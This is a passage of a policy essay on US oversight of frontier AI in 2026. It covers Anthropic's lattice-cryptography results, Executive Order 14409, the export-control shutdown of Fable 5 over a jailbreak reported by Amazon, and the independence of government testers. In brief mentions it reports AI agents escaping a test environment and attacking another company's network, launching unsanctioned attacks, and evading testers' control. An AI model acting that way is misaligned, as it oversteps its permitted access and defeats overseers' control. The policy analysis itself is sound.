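The public set came from Anthropic, which on November 30 published results about lattice cryptography found by unreleased Claude models, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Lattice cryptography is a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break much of today's encryption. Anthropic had sent the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their review appeared on the same day as the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial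 Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The main result is a quantum attack on some problems involving module lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is quasi-polynomial, so as the problem gets larger, the number of steps grows much more slowly than the exponential rate designers had expected. But the review group found that, at the sizes the standards actually use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible.

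Some invented formulas show how both can be true. Let n be the size of the mathematical problem that protects a message. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). When n is 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new attack is far slower. When n is 16,384, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2²⁷⁴⁴, so the new attack is faster, although nobody could carry out either. The new attack still matters because it means that making the problem larger adds much less security than designers had thought.

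The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody yet knows whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the real standards. It still recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support and designing systems so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits likewise writes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026).

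Anthropic had published similar work in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish both without putting anyone at immediate risk.

On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster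 switch, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

It was unclear whether the officials meant Anthropic's results, which had been published only two days before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the next day that they didn't. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the new discovery was valid, concerned algorithms in use now, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse said the NSA should answer questions about who had made it.

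Government warnings about encryption caused confusion. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

There is a good case for withholding the method, because if the discovery is serious, publishing it could expose everything the old algorithms protect long before operators could replace them. But secrecy gives the NSA, which gathers intelligence by reading foreign communications, a lot of influence over what everyone else learns about a weakness in encryption. It isn't publicly known whether these discoveries went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Even if they did, under its charter agencies send flaws in any NSA-approved cryptographic function to the NSA, which then submits them to the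 board.

The NSA's warning counts in its favour, because an agency that hoped to exploit the weakness for years would have had good reason to keep quiet. The NSA may also have judged that the weakness wouldn't stay secret. More than one AI company made disclosures, and if they found the same weakness independently, a foreign government with a good model could find it too.

Officials could have named the affected algorithms without describing the attack. A bank would then know which systems to replace first, but attackers would also know which algorithms to target with their models, as they did after the PHP leak. Alternatively, the NSA could let a few outside cryptographers with security clearances examine the discoveries and say publicly whether the official warning matches the danger. Anthropic's reviewers needed only two weeks to produce an assessment with instructions for operators.

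## When voluntary cooperation becomes compulsory

CAISI's testing agreements, Gold Eagle and most sharing of threat information are formally voluntary. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, shortly after asking it to withdraw one of them. Developers that receive a government request now have to consider what might happen if they refuse.

### What makes cooperation voluntary

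Cooperation is voluntary if a company that refuses loses only the benefit on offer. Anthropic seems to have had this freedom when it decided not to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The company lost the chance to learn from the institute's findings, but there is no sign that the British government punished it.

A contract binds a company only after it has chosen to sign. A licence permits something the law otherwise forbids, so a company that won't apply for one has to give up the activity. A request backed by a threat is harder to recognise, because the official who asks and the company that agrees can both truthfully report that no law required it. Whether the company had a real choice depends on what it expected to happen if it refused.

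It can also be hard to tell a penalty from a lost benefit. If an agency offers free testing in return for early access, it is fair that a company that declines to share its model doesn't get the testing. But if the agency then cancels the company's unrelated contracts, it is imposing a penalty.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In May, President Trump was about to sign an order that would have given the government early access to models for up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former "AI czar", lobbied against the order. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical but cut the window to 30 days.

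Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above the benchmark's threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public won't get to comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on federal standards.

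Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies
- give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although people often describe it as a review before public release. If a company gave the government 30 days and then gave its partners another 60, the public would wait 90. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still follow the framework.

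The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The omission matters for competition as well as security, because a company that gets the best model weeks before its competitors may gain an advantage.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because section 5 preserves whatever powers officials have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue simply because the framework had stopped being voluntary.

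Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcomed the order's rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that the review could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order builds the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system even as it disclaims one, because any such system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

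### What the cyber threshold leaves out

The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

For general-purpose models this gap may be small now, because the best ones tend to be good at both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with blocks on high-risk requests in both fields, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). So the government might well see most of the general-purpose models that worry biologists. But the agencies in charge specialise in finance, intelligence and computer security. Section 3 names neither a health agency nor the Energy Department, although it allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate".

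A specialised model that designs proteins would probably never reach a hacking threshold. CAISI can test models for biological risks, but only if their developers have signed agreements with it, and the public terms of those agreements include no equivalent of the NSA's designation.

The White House could have added a second threshold for biology, but it would have been harder to set because testers can't directly measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its models had crossed the CB-2 threshold, which suggests that a government would also have to rely heavily on a few experts' judgment.

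### How the government shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, UK AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved the release. If so, Anthropic had already done much of what the voluntary framework would call for.

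On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) writes in *A warning from Amazon* that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Sacks, who still advises the White House on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source said the company never refused to fix anything.

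Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before issuing any order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Amodei resisted the request. The order came on June 12, so whatever officials called the request, refusing it carried a penalty.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

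The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Checking would have been difficult even with more time, because Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' users as well as its direct users. Many people reach Claude through other companies' software, which sends requests automatically, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

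A nationality rule is also an odd response to a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian engineer protecting a power grid lost access. The rule makes more sense as protection against foreign spies.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

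Anthropic later tested the claim and reports that several less capable models found the vulnerabilities that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

According to FOX Business, administration officials described something much worse, a workaround found by Amazon and five other companies that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. The government has published no evidence for this. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but its account is more specific, and CAISI reportedly agreed that even the original safeguards were very strong. On the public evidence, the jailbreak seems to have been minor.

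Security professionals criticised the order because it took a useful tool away from defenders. In an open letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they wrote that there was no "real risk to justify it", but they couldn't have known what secret evidence the government had.

### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic restore access for its own foreign employees and for organisations listed in an annex. According to Bove, the annex lists over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

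Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a term used in licensing, which section 3 was not supposed to authorise.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models, tell it about significant jailbreaks, share threat reports with it before publishing them, and take part in Gold Eagle. It also said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

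It isn't clear which of these promises the government demanded. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he didn't explain what that meant. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five U.S. senators later asked what legal authority officials have to require changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how they record such demands.

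### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent these letters to companies that sell semiconductors to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but nobody had used one to cut off every foreign national.

One of the two rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it does not appear to cover a hospital in Canada. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

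A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Claude a question gets an answer but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's export control bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau power over such access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have that power.

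Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

The process was also unusual. Four members from both parties asked in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't need one. He also denied that a phone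 call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

A court may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. Commerce could therefore try the same approach again.

The government might have a stronger legal case for restricting biology models than cyber models. Just Security notes that Commerce can require a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. That rule fits a model that helps someone make a biological weapon much better than one that finds software flaws. The government would still have to show that answering a question is an export. But developers shouldn't assume that it can't act against a dangerous biology model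 just because the NSA's threshold omits biology.

### GPT-5.6 and the case that this is licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer or to start with only about 20. The list of partners was secret and nobody could apply to join it, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

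OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited one.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, calls this "de facto involuntary licensing". It argues that the system is worse than an ordinary licence in one respect, because nobody knows what a company has to do to get approval, and suggests that even the administration doesn't know.

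In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues more broadly that the government now decides what standards the most capable models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, as a licensing authority would. He accepts that no single step created this system. He worries most about favouritism. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's product while approving a rival's. Conner has no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect.

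OpenAI's cooperation doesn't prove that it felt threatened. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the Anthropic shutdown. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway, to keep good relations or because it shared some of the government's concerns.

Officials' later statements are more telling. Nolan reports that one official told Axios any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Kessler's statement in July was a threat, even if he meant it as a description of the law. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

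The threat can work even if the order behind it is unlawful, because developers lose so much from delay. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day shutdown uses up about 15% of it, and a company that sues may not win until long after the period has ended. The company would lose less by agreeing to a 12-day delay than by being shut down for 18 days, even if it was certain to win in court eventually.

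For developers of models as capable as Mythos, section 3 is voluntary only in form. It is closer to a request backed by a threat than to a licensing system, because a company that released such a model without asking would break no law until the government issued an order, and the government would then have to defend that order. The threat probably doesn't apply to most models, since the official who spoke to Axios said that other models then on the market were less dangerous.

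### The government's case

Officials had to decide quickly because a working jailbreak can spread online within hours. Commerce acted the day after Amazon's warning, much sooner than a public notice process would have allowed. Senior officials told Politico that they turned to export controls only after spending hours asking Anthropic to cooperate.

This is a good argument for letting the government suspend a model at once, but it doesn't justify making Anthropic wait for the evidence or leaving the public without it months later.

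The government may also have had secret evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak, though Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Publishing such evidence might reveal how an intelligence agency got it. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was a reason for the order, officials failed to consult Anthropic, which was best placed to check it because the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

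The general danger is much less in doubt. Anthropic itself held back Mythos Preview in April. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The five senators, who criticised the administration's handling of the Anthropic case, cited that incident as a reason the government can't be passive.

Voluntary cooperation also fails when a company and the government disagree about a danger. Amodei thought the jailbreak was minor and kept the model on sale. He seems to have been right, but another chief executive might be wrong and have just as much money at stake. The government would then have no way to protect the public if it could only ask the company to stop selling the model.

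### A legal power to block releases

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. On June 10, two days before the shutdown, Amodei published an essay arguing that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail independent safety tests. The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model* reports that he compared this power to aviation regulators' ability to ground unsafe aircraft. The company supported such a power again in its statement on the order, provided that a statute made the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

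Conner also wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, with disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule a restriction. The table compares such a law with existing arrangements.

| | Section 3 of the executive order | The June export controls | A law of the kind proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes, on paper | No | No |
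| Criteria | Classified | None published | Published |
| Reasons for a decision | Nothing specified | No details in the first letter | Required |
| How to challenge it | No enforceable rights | Sue | A set process, with appeal to a court |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days' early access | None | Temporary |

Such a law would take away the developer's formal right to refuse, but it would limit what the government could demand. The government would have to explain what was wrong with a model, so the developer would know what it had to fix.

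Congress could require the government to publish the level of danger that justifies a block, while letting the NSA keep its benchmark secret from attackers. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would apparently have scored low on the first criterion, because many other models could do the same things. Developers shouldn't set their own standard, but a scoring system like this would help officials distinguish a minor jailbreak from an emergency.

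A law could also preserve the government's ability to act quickly. For example, it might let Commerce suspend a model immediately for seven days but require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. American courts already examine classified evidence in closed hearings, so the government could seek an extension without making that evidence public. Under that rule, the government would have had to make its case against Fable 5 to a judge by June 19 or let the model return.

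Sceptics of regulation reasonably worry that officials would stretch such a power. When Trump signed the order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that open-ended rules could give officials influence over models' output as well as their security. Congress could limit the law to specified dangers, such as serious cyberattacks and biological weapons. That would also close the gap that section 3 leaves for biology. A law might still favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and long testing periods, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's risks to get rules that suit it. But the informal system also favours large companies, since a small developer's chief executive is unlikely to get a call with the commerce secretary.

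The administration has shown little interest in a new law. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

By early December 2026, Congress seemed to have passed no law that specifically allowed the government to block a frontier model, or that limited its use of export controls to do so. Members had held hearings and sent letters, and senators gave the administration 30 days from August 3 to explain its standards and how a company could appeal. A bipartisan draft for a federal AI framework appeared in June, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Conner (2026) describes two later bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the unpublished framework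 covered, or whether a company that joined could also share its models with foreign governments.

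## Whether government testers can be independent

Anthropic wants governments to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, which requires someone independent to run the tests. CAISI and UK AISI are the obvious candidates, but both belong to governments that use AI models and want their own AI industries to do well. Neither can examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

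### Four kinds of independence

A tester is independent of the company if it can report a bad result without losing anything it needs. It is independent of political direction if politicians can't decide which models it examines or what it concludes. It is independent of the government's interests as a customer if officials who want to buy the model have no say in its findings. It also needs enough expertise to check the developer's models without relying on the developer to interpret the results.

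A tester can have one kind of independence and lack another. METR takes no orders from any government and had no fee to lose when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could still edit the summary. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking and doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill to keep it, but it is part of a department that buys AI models. CAISI borrows experts from the Defense Department, among others, which makes it somewhat less independent of the state as a customer.

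Testers can also judge independently without having influence. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, though its parent department had forced the model offline over them.

### Stigler's account of capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Many people assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation themselves and shape it for their own benefit. His argument has three main premises:

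1. The state can give an industry valuable things that nobody else can, such as subsidies or rules that keep out competitors.
2. A few firms gain a lot from such rules, while the cost is spread so thinly that most people don't notice it.
3. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both.

Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and gives four firms $50 million each. No household would spend an afternoon fighting it, but each firm could spend millions defending it and still profit. One of Stigler's examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a new major carrier since it was created in 1938.

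The first premise fits CAISI poorly, because CAISI can't keep a rival off the market or pay a subsidy. The most it can offer a company is the prestige of having passed a government test. The premise fits better where officials decide who may use a model, as they did with GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. A company that got its own model approved quickly and a rival's delayed would gain the sort of favour that Stigler described.

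The second premise holds because a few developers bear the cost of a delayed release, while the risk from a dangerous model falls on everyone.

The third premise needs adapting, because testers don't run for office. But they do need models to test and people who can test them. Later writers on regulatory capture have paid more attention to this kind of dependence, and to officials who come to share the industry's outlook.

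Testers depend on companies for access. Anthropic had good reason to pause some external cyber evaluations after UK AISI's July incident, but the pause showed the institute's staff how quickly a company can withdraw its help.

Government testing institutes and AI companies also hire from the same small pool. Paul Christiano, an early head of AI safety at the US institute, had led a research team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the British institute in 2024 to lead its research, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A tester's next job may be more of a worry than a past one, since people often leave a company because they disagree with it. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic in two years has a reason to be agreeable, but also a reason to impress the company by finding a serious flaw.

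The effect of shared aims on independence is harder to judge. CAISI has to evaluate American companies' models and also protect those companies from "burdensome" foreign regulation. Britain is relying on OpenAI and Anthropic for credits for its AI Biosecurity Lab. These ties often do no harm, because the tester and the company both want to fix jailbreaks. Their aims conflict when the right response to a bad result is to delay a profitable model.

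Defenders of the present system can point to the serious flaws that both agencies found in 2025, when repeated contact with the companies made the agencies better at testing. An outside tester who kept a proper distance from the companies would probably have found less.

These are good replies to the claim that close contact makes testers useless, but they don't settle whether it makes them lenient. A company benefits when testers find a flaw privately and let it make the repair. Publishing a result that the company would rather keep private is a better sign of independence. UK AISI did this in September with its report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. The evidence on CAISI is weaker. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese models, so CAISI's assessments of them don't show how it would treat an embarrassing result about an American one.

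Government testers are vulnerable to capture by AI companies, but there is little evidence that the companies have softened the testers' findings. In 2026 most of the visible pressure on testing came from the White House.

### The US request concerning UK AISI

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

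The White House was asking for access first, not for a permanent ban. A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Its announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Anthropic may therefore have had less choice than it first seemed, because the US government might have punished it for giving the institute access.

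OpenAI's actions are much less clear, and it declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to the models the two companies launched on September 22: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Neither company would confirm to Kelly that it had withheld its models from the institute.

The security argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in American systems, it makes sense to look for them before more people get the model. UK AISI had also recently lost control of agents during a test. But Anthropic was already giving Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, and a specialist government laboratory in an allied country doesn't seem a greater risk than those organisations. The request would also have delayed biological testing, which the security argument has little to do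 with.

A government that tests second may also not get to test a model before release. If a company finishes a model 30 days before launch and the US government tests it for 25 days, UK AISI has only five days left.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that developers may again give the institute models before release without getting into trouble with Washington. President Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately respond to questions. If the report is right, sharing is voluntary again, as it was under the old arrangement, and either company can still refuse.

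UK AISI doesn't answer to the US government, but a US request could interrupt its work because it depends on companies that have to consider what that government wants. More money or better staff would not have protected it from this.

### The Pentagon as buyer and judge

The US government also buys the models that its agencies test. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and, according to Salem, set a deadline of February 27, 2026.

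Amodei refused. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and said that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) calls the designation unprecedented for an American company. Anthropic said it would challenge any formal designation in court.

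The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint as a customer. Armed forces need to know that their software will work in a crisis, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had reportedly argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming nuclear missile. Many people would rather leave such decisions to an elected government than to a software company. If the Pentagon had simply bought from another company, nobody could have objected much.

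Calling the company a security risk suggests that its product is dangerous to rely on, but the dispute was over contract terms, and Hegseth had been demanding wider use of Claude. Giving agencies six months to stop using it is also hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI says the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. That sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for, but the terms may differ in important ways. Bloomberg Government notes that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had at first promised only "human responsibility for the use of force", which is weaker than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks said that the Pentagon had offered to include some of the company's language, but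 that Anthropic feared officials could ignore the limits when they chose. OpenAI said it disagreed with the designation of Anthropic.

A government that both buys and tests AI models could distort the results in either direction. Officials who want to use a model soon would welcome a quick pass. Those in a dispute with its developer might prefer that it fail, because a failed test would sound more persuasive in court than a disagreement over terms. Military users may also want the model to refuse fewer requests, while testers are trying to strengthen its safeguards.

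None of this seems to have changed any of CAISI's results. In May 2026, less than three months after Trump's order, CAISI said its partnership with Anthropic was continuing. That is a good sign, since dropping the company would have been the easiest way to please the president.

The government's interest as a customer is growing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Executive Gov reports that defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to review their buying procedures so they could adopt advanced models quickly. The memorandum also asks for reliable and controllable systems, which gives agencies a reason to test models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* warns of a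 need for leverage "to guard against capture by a few firms". If an agency comes to depend on one supplier's model, a bad test result becomes awkward for both.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies. He said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). The force is also to consult consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

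Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other three leaders are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary
- Scott Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton will now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, an unusual job for an intelligence chief.

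The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders nevertheless said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and warned that delays and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". They cited no law that requires companies to report to them. But Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and Bessent's department runs Gold Eagle, so ignoring them would be risky for a developer.

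The force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should deal with AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The White House's account of the meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

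Michael will build the system through which companies warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. He comes from the department that buys their models and that had called one of the companies a supply-chain risk eight months earlier. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Even if Michael handles such cases fairly, Anthropic has good reason to wonder how the Pentagon will use the information it receives. It would be better if a body that buys nothing from the companies, such as CAISI, received the warnings and passed on what the military needs.

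CISA is "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller, although it has long been the government's main contact for the operators of civilian infrastructure. Without it, the force has to rebuild relationships that CISA already had. Geller's headline also mentions problems with expertise, and the choice of leaders supports this. The leaders have experience in finance, law and business, but none is known for work on computer security or biology. Their staff and the science advisers could provide some of the missing expertise. So could the three senior CAISI officials who were reportedly due to move to the White House in October, but their move would leave CAISI with fewer experts to do the testing.

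The force coordinates rather than tests, so its lack of independence from politics isn't a fault in itself. Presidents need people to carry out their policies. The danger is that companies and agencies will treat it as the body that decides what happens to a model, and that CAISI's findings will matter as little as they seem to have in June.

### What could make testers more independent

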